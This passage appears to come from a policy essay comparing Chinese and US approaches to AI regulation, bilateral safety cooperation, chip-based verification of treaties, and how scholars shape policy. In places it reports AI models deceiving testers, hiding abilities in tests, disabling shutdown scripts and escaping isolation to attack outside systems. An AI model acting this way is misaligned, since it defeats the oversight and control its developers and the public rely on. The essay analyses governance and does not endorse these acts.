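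The Nanjing draft bans some uses, including large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. Its high-risk list mostly consists of settings where AI might be used, such as courts, schools, hospitals and critical infrastructure, but it also covers systems with abilities such as "social mobilization" and "deep synthesis" (making realistic fake media) if these could cause systemic risk. Those abilities relate more to disinformation than to hacking, though a separate category for threats to life, safety or major property would probably cover the model in the example. The draft divides duties among developers, providers, deployers and users and leaves the detail to later regulations, which should make it easier to pass than the longer drafts but harder to judge in advance.

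### Where the legislation stands

None of the three drafts has legal force. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed an AI law for submission to the national legislature. The legislature put AI legislation in its own plans for 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft by mid-2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026). China also had no single AI regulator. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that directs the state to support innovation and strengthen ethical and safety supervision but creates no detailed duties for companies.

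Some scholars still favor a general AI law. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, wants a dedicated statute whose main purpose is to build trust in AI. In April 2026, however, two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one saying that conditions were "not ripe". *中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("China's AI legislation") predicts that drafting will go ahead but warns against imposing strict rules on all AI at once out of "risk anxiety". New work on expert drafts was still appearing in AI Safety in China in October.

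### Do Americans regulate models and Chinese scholars regulate uses?

A common summary is that American scholars want to regulate models, while Chinese scholars want to regulate uses and services. This is partly true. Compute thresholds apply to models. China's binding rules each cover a type of service, such as recommendation algorithms or AI companions, and its generative AI rules exempt research that isn't open to the public. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法* ("AI legislation"), recommend adjusting regulation to the situation in which people use AI. Zhang Linghan's draft has separate articles for courts, news, medicine and self-driving cars.

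But the summary fits China's existing rules better than it fits Chinese scholars' proposals. The Academy's permits would apply before a developer trained anything, earlier than the rules in most American proposals. Zhang's draft uses computing power as one test for critical AI, and even the Nanjing draft covers what a system can do as well as where people use it.

Some American scholars are exceptions too. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences outside the model. Ball wants the law to cover whole companies, including their research practices and the models they use only internally, because developers now change their models almost weekly and may soon have models that never stop learning. He accepts that the law should punish harmful uses, but thinks that isn't enough. If the law did only that and AI agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one, while the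 developer would have little duty to prevent more.

Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* ("Paternalistic control, night-watchman care and companion regulation"), describe the American approach as that of a night watchman, who leaves innovation mostly alone, and the Chinese approach as more like that of a companion. The companion label suits Zhang's draft, which devotes 18 of its 96 articles to promoting the industry with public computing power, shared data and tax credits. Ball's proposal instead offers developers protection from lawsuits.

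## Cooperation between the two countries

China and the United States each have little legal power over AI developers in the other country, yet an AI agent that escapes in one could do damage in the other within hours. Scholars have proposed several kinds of cooperation, which differ mainly in how much the two governments would have to trust each other.

Sharing research requires less trust than other forms of cooperation. If a group at Tsinghua publishes a method for detecting deceptive models, a group at Berkeley can test it, whatever its members think of the Chinese government. The risk is that a partner could learn something dangerous. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains some of the information needed to make one, so scientists can share general methods more freely than the test questions.

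Shared standards, such as rules for testing a product or labelling a fake video, require each country to believe that the other's companies follow them. But foreign customers can often test the product themselves, and a company that wants to sell abroad has its own reasons to comply.

Crisis communication is harder. Suppose an AI agent built by a Chinese company starts breaking into American hospital networks, and Beijing calls Washington to say it was an accident. Beijing has to admit an embarrassing failure to a rival, and Washington has to decide quickly whether to believe it. The explanation is more convincing if it includes something the Americans can check, such as which computers the agent is using. The other government also has to take the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a call between the two countries' defence chiefs.

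Binding limits require the most trust, because each country would give up something valuable, such as a bigger training run, and could gain by secretly cheating. Verification can replace some of that trust, but only if each country lets the other closely inspect its most valuable laboratories.

### Where official documents overlap

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects on which the two countries already have similar views. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The government documents came from a database of digital policy and from Concordia's 2023 survey. They added company white papers and papers announcing new models, because companies influence policy in both countries. They left out local rules, think-tank reports and international declarations, but included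 two of the Chinese expert draft laws as an exception.

Researchers who read both languages went through each document line by line and tagged passages by type of risk and type of governance, using categories adapted from a CSET project. This gave them 430 quotations. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and discussed where their judgments differed.

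| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

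The strong overlaps are the least informative, since almost everyone wants AI to be reliable. Dangerous capabilities are a more informative comparison. Officials in both countries had mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but the Americans asked how much a model adds to what an attacker could already find online. CAICT grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography under "content security". Americans also discussed self-replication and escape from human control far more than the Chinese did.

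The evidence is lopsided, since the executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations and companies supplied nearly half of the Chinese ones. To some extent, the study compares Biden's officials with Alibaba and Tencent. Many of the executive branch quotations come from President Biden's rescinded executive order. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the order, and also that the topics on which countries agree aren't necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

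Their recommendations require modest trust. Governments would discuss how to test models for abilities that matter to national security, and how to keep those models away from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would handle ordinary product safety. An American-led industry coalition that labels AI-generated content would admit Chinese companies or hold separate talks with them. Unofficial dialogues would cover newer ideas such as compute thresholds.

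The recommendation about terrorists and criminals looks like the best of these, because neither government gains if thieves steal a model. But it has become harder to apply, because anyone can download an open-weight model.

### What scientists have signed together

Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio started a series of scientists' meetings in 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao, Zhang and Russell signed each of the first three statements.

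The demands became more specific over time. The first meeting, near Oxford, ended with a call for coordinated global action. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants named red lines for AI, including copying or improving itself autonomously, seeking power and deceiving its creators. In Venice that September, they turned to enforcement. Under the proposals in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, developers would have to show their own governments that their systems won't cross the red lines, and countries could make market access depend on compliance with global standards.

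The fourth statement, signed in Shanghai in July 2025, was more urgent. Concordia AI notes that earlier statements had mostly placed the dangers in the future, whereas this one described systems that already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". It called for safety assurances from developers, research on AI that is safe by design, and verifiable global red lines for AI behaviour. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Dan Hendrycks, Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI start-up StepFun.

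A red line against deception is easy to agree on but hard to check, because models may behave better during tests. AI already speeds up AI research, so a red line against self-improvement would require deciding how much human involvement is enough.

Two wider appeals followed in the autumn of 2025. Chinese scientists were among those who signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a request for governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. In October the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Yao and Zhang signed the statement, which goes further than the IDAIS statements because it would stop a whole line of research. It is only one sentence long, however, and doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the ban.

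The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a different kind of joint work, because its contributors had to agree only on the evidence. Countries at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for the series of reports. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) say in their announcement that the experts had full discretion over the content. The report has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Chinese experts contributed to it, and China's nominee sat on its advisory panel.

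The report is useful because people in both countries can cite it without relying on a rival government's claims. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), cites it when warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.

### Proposals from Tsinghua

Xiao's essay opens *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a June 2026 collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. They have also produced three reports on terminology, which are useful given the confusion over the term "loss of control".

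Xiao worries most that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack as AI systems act more independently. Xiao wants better channels for reporting major incidents, joint discussion of how to test models, and confidence-building measures for military AI. These requests are reasonable, but an American official would notice that Xiao asks Washington to change its mindset and asks nothing comparable of Beijing.

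In November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that people must control nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, taking it to the United Nations, and later extending it to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and proposes that experts instead divide nuclear decisions into steps and look for those where AI is too dangerous.

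Sun accepts that verification problems and mistrust leave little room for more ambitious cooperation for now, so he would begin with less sensitive subjects such as jobs, disease forecasting and disaster response. Diplomats usually build trust this way, but it is slow. If forecasts that AI will take over AI research in 2027 are even roughly right, the two governments could still be discussing these subjects when they need an agreement on much greater dangers.

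In a July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, Xue Lan divided the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control, and effects on society as a whole (translated in Pekingnology, 2026). He called loss of control the most concerning and said it had already begun to emerge. CAICT had given it a medium-to-low priority only eight months earlier.

Xue argues that China came late to earlier industrial revolutions and could copy countries that had already made the mistakes. He says that China is now among the leaders in AI and has a responsibility to find the way forward, and he sees little reason to expect more from the United States. Praise for China's leadership is normal in that newspaper, so it is weak evidence of his private views. He was less clear when asked whether a pause in AI development could work. He said that AI improving itself without people was a stage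 to avoid, but didn't say how to avoid it.

### The United Nations and access to AI

Many Chinese scholars want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, and they treat access to AI as a governance issue. Xue says the UN's 193 members give it a legitimacy that no smaller group can match. He also thinks poorer countries can innovate by applying AI even if they can't build the largest models. Chinese companies would gain customers and learn from the new uses.

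The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, takes a similar position. Its 13 proposals include mutual recognition of testing between countries and a system for sharing information about threats. But Concordia notes that the conference, not the central government, issued the plan, and that no public body was clearly responsible for carrying it out.

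At the same conference, China's premier proposed a new intergovernmental body, which became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later, on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or European Union country joined. The number of founding members has since risen to 38, and China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026).

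Xue calls it a "complete misconception" that WAICO is meant to replace the UN, and says WAICO will turn ideas into action. Its members seem to want access to computing power and models above all. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iranian officials at the first summit, in Beijing, asked for both at affordable prices, along with a department for AI ethics. WAICO could spread Chinese standards among its members, but it can't limit American AI while the United States stays out.

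The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put help building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. China's emphasis on access is therefore good diplomacy, but it is less helpful for limiting the most dangerous systems, which would require agreement among very few countries. Xue himself says that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to build the largest models.

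### American arguments and the problem of verification

Some Americans think Beijing is ready for a serious agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has collected encouraging statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). They include Xi's call in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". DigiChina describes this as his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI, but says it is unclear whether he meant the same thing as Western safety researchers. A Party journal had just used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving people's judgment and power. MIRI has an obvious reason to look for good signs, but the statements are real and show that Beijing would at least find it awkward to refuse talks.

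A better argument for cooperation is that rivals can cooperate to avoid accidents without liking each other. Siddiqui and colleagues mention that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety to prevent unintended detonations. Neither country gave up its deterrent by doing so. This precedent supports crisis channels and the sharing of safety methods, but gives much less support to limits on AI development.

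President Trump has made the main argument against limits. After meeting Xi in September 2026, he said that America led by at least a year and wouldn't be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thought China wanted to stop American progress. But freezing both countries at their current level would preserve the American lead, so his estimate gives Beijing more reason than Washington to refuse. Trump's argument works only if China could secretly catch up during the freeze.

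An American who distrusts Beijing can fairly say that an unverified AI treaty would restrain only the country that kept its word. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a precedent. It had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme.

The most developed ideas for verification rely on chips, because large training runs need many thousands of them. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed roughly the following:

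1. Governments keep track of who owns the advanced chips.
2. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is training.
3. Developers keep a full record of each training run.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that the fingerprints match a run the developer has declared and the rules allow.

Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If a secret run uses a share f of the chips and they examine n at random, the chance that they pick at least one involved is

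1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a training run uses 1 percent of the chips, checking 300 chips at random gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. But this calculation covers only chips that inspectors know about, so those in a hidden data centre would never be sampled. American export controls may make this worse by giving China more reason to build its own chips, which the United States can't count as they leave the factory.

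Even if computing power could be counted perfectly, limiting it would not be enough for long, because algorithms improve. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, far fewer than today's biggest models use. If algorithms become five times as efficient each year, as Dean Ball's estimate implies, a run at that limit in three years would achieve as much as one of more than 10²⁶ operations today. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms. That restriction is much harder to verify, because scientists can develop ideas without a data centre and take them home.

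Verification must also keep companies' models secret, because an inspector who can see a model might be able to steal it. Engineers would therefore have to design checks that reveal only whether the rules were broken. Nobody has shown that a complete system of this kind works between rivals. Since neither government could safely rely on such a system yet, the sensible policy is to fund the research now and test the system first on small, declared computing clusters.

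### What officials have agreed

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before Biden and Xi reached their agreement on nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new official dialogue, and officials held its first meeting in September.

At their Washington summit later that month, the two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they named the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for all AI, so the talks aren't specifically about the kind of machine that Bostrom described.

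InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement of a US-China channel for AI incidents left open which incidents would justify using it, what each country would disclose and when the channel would start working. These details matter because a government under pressure will be tempted to decide that its own accident doesn't qualify.

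Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

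| Kind of cooperation | Proposed by scholars | Agreed or announced by officials, to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared research | Work on AI that is safe by design (IDAIS); joint discussion of testing (Xiao) | An expected exchange of testing practices |
| Shared standards | Product safety and content labels (Siddiqui and colleagues) | No joint standard announced |
| Crisis communication | Incident reports and contingency plans (IDAIS, Xiao) | A channel for AI incidents |
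| Binding limits | Verifiable red lines (IDAIS); a ban on superintelligence (Yao and Zhang, among others) | Human control of nuclear weapons (2024); human involvement in military decisions (2026); no public system to verify either |

The military understanding is weaker than it first sounds. No written statement from the summit includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes Bessent describing it in two ways. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing a target, but then spoke only of "major military actions", which probably wouldn't cover that.

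Specialists in both countries also doubt that having a person involved is enough. Qi Haotian writes in the CISS collection that AI is already embedded at many points in military systems, so the problem extends beyond who controls the launch button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He wants experts to work out specific scenarios in which an AI error could start or escalate a war. Scholars from both countries could begin that work now without access to secret systems.

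Back in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Days before the summit, his administration had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents in other countries. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, says that the United States seems to want both countries to manage the risks while it keeps its technological advantage. Beijing can accept that for an emergency phone line, which requires little of it, but would find it much harder to accept for a limit on training, because China would be agreeing to stay behind.

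## How scholars influence policy

In June 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called for better channels for reporting major AI incidents, and in September Trump and Xi agreed to set one up. This doesn't show that Xiao influenced them, because other people had asked for much the same thing, AI agents had escaped from test environments over the summer, and two governments that feared an accident could easily have thought of the idea themselves.

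A scholar influences a policy if, without the scholar's work, the policy would probably have been different or come at a different time. Access, agreement and citations don't establish this on their own. A scholar can meet officials regularly without changing policy, and an official who agrees with a scholar may have reached the same view independently. Officials also quote scholars to justify decisions they have already made.

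Four questions help to separate influence from the rest:

1. Did the idea appear in scholarship before officials adopted it?
2. Did its author have a route to the people who decided?
3. Does the official text contain the idea, preferably in recognisable wording?
4. Would the decision probably have been different without it?

Researchers can often use documents to answer the questions about timing and wording. The last question always needs judgement, because something else may explain the decision just as well. The test is also too strict for some kinds of influence and can miss ideas that spread slowly through a whole field, as Bostrom's did, and advice that governments keep secret.

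### American routes

The most visible way scholars influence American policy is by testifying before Congress, as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio did before a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Testimony is probably also one of the weakest ways, since senators choose the witnesses, often because they already know what the witnesses will say.

Commissioned reports can influence legislation directly. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Eric Schmidt as chair and Jason Matheny among the members. Its 2021 report included draft legislation that Congress could copy into a bill, and some of its recommendations became law.

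Staff exchanges involve scholars more directly in policymaking. A 1970 law lets universities and some nonprofits lend employees to federal agencies, usually for up to two years. Scholars on loan can write memos for senior officials while a policy is being decided, instead of commenting on it afterwards. State governments also appoint expert groups, which have more influence because Congress passes few laws on AI.

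### Chinese routes

The most prestigious way for a Chinese scholar to influence policy is to lecture at a Politburo study session, where an expert addresses the country's top leaders and recommends policies. Past lecturers have said that they prepared for months and that officials reviewed their drafts. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured on 25 April 2025 at only the second such session on AI. According to Singer and colleagues, the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

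Zheng clearly had access to the Party's leaders, but there is little evidence that he influenced them. His lecture isn't public. The leaders had already called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, nine months before the lecture, so they may have invited him because they were interested in the subject.

Internal reports, or *neican*, go to officials. If a leader writes a comment on one, the author's university may count it as an achievement, much like a journal article, which gives scholars a good reason to write for officials. Outsiders rarely see either the report or the comment. State Council advisers such as Xue Lan can also advise privately.

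State-affiliated institutes can also seek to influence policy publicly. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) describes a front-page article of 26 November in *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper. Its author was Fu Xiaoqiang, head of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has ties to the intelligence services. Fu complained that "technology runs ahead and institutions behind", and called for faster legislation on AI and a national network that would use AI to detect threats. Readers can't tell whether he was trying to persuade the leadership or preparing officials for something it had already decided.

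Standards committees let scholars help write the policy text itself. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, organised 26 institutes, universities and companies to draft its latest AI safety framework, according to the South Korean news site OhmyNews. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two bodies, both belonging to the internet regulator, which guided the work. Either a scholar or an official may therefore have written any given sentence.

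### The compute threshold

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report large training runs, an idea that came from scholarship. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published that July by Markus Anderljung and others, used 10²⁶ operations as an example of a simple threshold. In March, Jason Matheny of RAND had suggested to a Senate committee that the government use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make companies report large training runs and computing clusters. The order relied on the same law.

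Some research institutions had personal ties to the White House. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had recently worked there, and Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, had come from Georgetown University. *Politico* reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

The main alternative explanation is that the White House had already decided which companies to cover. In July 2023 it had persuaded leading companies to make voluntary promises about models more powerful than any then released. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a threshold of 10²⁶ was likewise aimed at more powerful models. The threshold also placed no immediate burden on companies, since no known model exceeded it. Several of Anderljung's co-authors worked for AI companies, which makes it hard to separate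 scholarly advice from industry advice.

Without the scholars, the order would probably still have required some kind of reporting, but officials could have defined the models by cost, number of parameters or capabilities. The choice of training compute as the measure, and perhaps of the number itself, is a convincing case of influence.

The threshold did not last long in federal policy, though it survived in California. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but Trump rescinded the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

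### California's report and law

On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. He objected that the bill focused on the biggest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton had supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had opposed it in print.

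Newsom then asked Li to lead an expert group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June. Scott Singer, one of the report's two lead writers, also co-wrote the main English-language study of China's AI safety association. The report recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, whistleblowers have legal protection, outsiders evaluate models, and the state collect reports of harmful incidents.

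The state senator behind the vetoed bill introduced SB 53 in January 2025, with whistleblower protection and a plan for public computing power. In July, after the report came out, the senator added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. Its main requirements apply to companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year.

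The law easily meets the first three parts of the test. Its opening findings cite the expert group, and the finding on balancing AI's benefits against its risks closely follows the first principle in the group's report. It is harder to show that the law would have been different without the scholars. The vetoed bill had already included safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so the senator didn't need scholars to suggest them. Leading companies had also begun to publish safety plans voluntarily, so a law requiring what they already did was easier for them to accept.

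The report's contribution was mostly political. It gave Newsom a respectable basis for signing a bill about large models after rejecting an earlier one, and probably made the law's disclosure rules more detailed. It had less effect where its proposals went beyond what companies were already doing. For example, it favoured outside evaluation, but the law does not require audits. Newsom had chosen a prominent opponent of the first bill to help lead the group that wrote the report, so he had some idea of the advice he would get.

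### China's AI safety association

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Singer and colleagues describe how a few well-connected Chinese scholars then set out to create a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

Several Chinese panellists at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference in June 2024 welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. That month, Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". Groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become the national institute, and some put up websites on which they claimed to represent it. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is almost the same as the Chinese name the association later took.

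The association launched in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. Fu Ying wrote that the government supported it, and AI Frontiers reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, confirmed this. Singer and colleagues reprint the association's founding document, which calls for agreed thresholds to give early warning of AI with potentially "catastrophic or existential risks".

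Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in international talks. This seems right. The association's website was only in English, it had no staff or budget of its own, and unlike the British and American institutes, it didn't test models. It was also a network of existing bodies, so the government didn't have to choose between rivals.

But a wish to attend meetings doesn't explain what the association chose to discuss. France and India announced their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control, and Beijing could easily have done the same. The people involved best explain why the Chinese document discussed existential risk, since Andrew Yao, Xue and Zeng had been warning about it for years.

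The scholars therefore probably shaped the association a good deal, though they didn't invent the idea, and China might have created a similar body without them. Their influence on policy inside China is much less certain. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, companies repeated a set of safety commitments under the association's name. DeepSeek, which had signed the first version in December 2024, was not among them. The association may also be losing its diplomatic role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new world AI organisation in Shanghai would replace it as China's main body for international work on AI safety.

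### Loss of control in official texts

TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024. The frameworks are not binding, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the committee China's most influential AI standards body. The frameworks, along with speeches and Party articles, show how loss of control over AI entered official language.

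| Date | Text | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms from the expert committee that Xue Lan chaired | AI should always be under human control |
| October 2023 | China's Global AI Governance Initiative | The same principle |
| 9 September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Future AI might gain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control |
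| 15 September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | A sudden leap in intelligence might lead to this; a new principle of "preventing loss of control" |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | AI should always be under human control; timely measures to prevent loss of control |
| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, perhaps beyond human prediction and control |
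| 16 November 2026 | Article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal | In an "intelligence explosion", AI's goals could diverge from what people expect and threaten human survival |

The evidence that scholars influenced policy is strongest for 2024. Chinese scholars had already made the argument in the Academy of Engineering's journal in 2021 and in the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024, which included AI that copies itself or seeks power. Six months later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) described a future AI that does both, according to Reuters. The framework also mentions self-awareness, which the 2021 article emphasises but Russell's version of the argument doesn't need. This suggests that the drafters drew on Chinese scholarship and not only on foreign reports. Two weeks before the framework came out, Sheehan (2024)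 had described a significant shift in China's debate on AI safety.

The 2025 framework made the danger more prominent. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) quotes its warning of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes the committee also introduced grades of risk. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

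By 2026, wording was moving in both directions between scholars and Xi. "Preventing loss of control" (防范失控) was in the committee's earlier framework ten months before Xi used the phrase in Shanghai. But TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) copies whole clauses from the Chinese text of Xi's speech. One is a call for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, most of which had already appeared in the summary of the April 2025 Politburo session. The drafters also present the framework as part of the search for answers to four questions that Xi (2026) asked in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, including how people should get along with thinking machines. A scholar's phrase can thus reach the leader and return to scholars as an instruction. Read alone, the 2026 texts would suggest that Xi had influenced the scholars, which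 is only partly true.

Another sentence in the 2026 framework resembles the warning Zheng gave in Shanghai in July 2025. In it, the drafters ask whether the speed and direction of AI's progress will exceed human prediction and control. This is a fairly natural way to express the worry, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

Several factors other than scholarship could explain these policies. Real incidents clearly affected the latest framework, which describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities in tests, and broke out of isolation to attack outside systems. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, says Chinese rules often follow incidents, citing protests by Wuhan taxi drivers against driverless cars that caught the leadership's attention. But most of the incidents in the framework happened too late to explain the 2024 wording.

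Officials also worry about the Party's own security. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks of AI, including a threat to the political regime. An AI that no human controls would also be outside the Party's control. This may explain why leaders were receptive, but the government has also written about machines that copy themselves, which it would have little reason to do if it were concerned only with political stability.

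Geopolitechs suggests a bureaucratic motive, since the annual frameworks help the internet regulator keep its influence over AI policy. This explains the annual schedule better than it explains the contents, some of which foreign policy clearly shaped. The drafters list export controls by "individual countries" among the risks inherent in AI, in the same chapter as the risk that models deceive their testers.

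Foreign warnings explain less about TC260's new framework than its timing suggests. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry pointed to the framework when journalists asked about warnings from American AI researchers. TC260 had released it only the day before, but had also released a version in each of the previous two Septembers, and much of the wording comes from those versions.

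Scholars very probably brought this danger into official texts earlier, and in more detail, than officials would have done alone. Their effect on binding policy is smaller. The 2026 framework still calls innovation and development the "first priority". The closest thing to a practical result is the guidance on AI agents issued in May 2026 by three government bodies, which named "operational loss of control" as a risk and asked developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Both measures concern ordinary agents in use today, and regulators could have wanted them without any concern about superintelligence.

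The *Qiushi* article is the hardest text to interpret. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The term for "intelligence explosion", *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), can also mean something looser, like a burst of intelligence. Bostrom, and later Chinese scientists, had made the same argument for years. But the article came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and Xinhua had already noted in its review of AI news in September that the two governments would hold their next AI talks in November, so Beijing had an obvious diplomatic reason to sound serious about the danger that month.

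The article didn't change the official line on development. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* mocked an American prediction that Beijing would soon panic about AI and clamp down on its companies, and praised China's drive to spread AI through the economy. Until the article leads to an official decision, it is evidence that scholars' language has reached a high level of the Party, but not that scholars have changed what the Party does.

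### Advice that governments ignored

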